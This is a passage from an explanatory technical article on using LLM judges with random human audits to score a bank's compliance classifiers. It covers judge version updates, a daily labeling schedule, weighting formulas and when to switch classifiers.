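A provider may update a judge without the bank asking for it. The escalation threshold then loses its guarantee, because the bank chose it for the old version's confidence. The random audit is safer because each correction uses the judge's own label for that message, so the average still equals the human loss even if the version changes partway through the day. Only the noise changes, because the new version has a different r and a different best λ.

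When a judge serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues follow a version update by rescoring all the human-labelled test responses, checking that the old threshold still meets the accuracy target, and repeating the training runs with the new version. A completely new judge has to go through every check, including a human audit. Rescoring 4,324 responses with a new version of Jev cost $0.14, and the two versions agreed on 98% to 99% of them.

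They also advise against choosing a new threshold if the old one still passes. Repeating their selection on 100 cases would have lowered the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two cases, and more responses would have gone without a second check for no good reason. Judges that give absolute scores need particular care, since Zheng and colleagues expect these scores to shift more than comparisons when the model behind a judge changes.

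### A schedule for 200 labels a day

Suppose the bank's three classifiers disagree on 2,000 of each day's 10,000 messages, including the 1,800 or so on which A and B differ. At the price assumed earlier, running all three on everything costs $1.50 a day, so the bank doesn't need separate adaptation and compliance phases. The team could divide its labels like this:

| Labels per day | Source | Use |
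|---|---|---|
| 100 | Random draw from the 2,000 disagreements | Update the expert weights |
| 60 | Random draw from the other 8,000 | Look for mistakes that all three classifiers share |
| 20 | Customers' reports | Draft new rules |
| 20 | Second label on messages already drawn that day | Measure how often reviewers disagree |

The labeling takes about three hours and twenty minutes at a minute per label, or 13 hours at the AEGIS annotators' pace. Reviewers shouldn't see labels from the judge, the classifiers or each other.

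**Every day**, the judge labels all 2,000 disagreements, for about $24 with GPT-6 Astra or eight cents with Jev. The software then updates each classifier's total with the corrected loss. Because q is 5%, each human label counts 20 times. A learning rate of 0.0025 keeps that label's effect on a weight near the usual 5%. In the first week, the bank sets λ to zero, so the judge's labels have no effect. After that, it uses the previous week's 500 labelled disagreements to measure r and sets λ to 1 − 2r, or to zero if r is above about 40%.

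Every Friday, the bank decides whether to switch to a different leading classifier. It can borrow LiSA's test, with s as the number of labelled disagreements the challenger got right and c as the number it got wrong, and switch only if the 5% quantile is above 0.5. In the shared-error example, A would be right in about 275 of 450 disagreements with B in a week. The quantile would be 0.57, and A would have about 148 times B's weight, even with the judge left out. The bank should fix the day of the decision in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains that ordinary statistical guarantees generally fail if someone keeps checking and stops when the result looks clear.

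When reports suggest a rule, a reviewer confirms each report, and the rule takes effect only after cases from at least five different customers support it. Reports are never used to compute the expert weights.

When the judge changes, the bank rescores the last week's 900 labelled messages and measures r again before using the new version's labels. The rescoring costs about $11 with GPT-6 Astra.

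The 60 labels on unanimous messages are the weakest part of the schedule. If reviewers find no missed violations in a week's 300 labels, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, or 80 messages a day. Lowering that limit to 0.25% would take four weeks without a miss.
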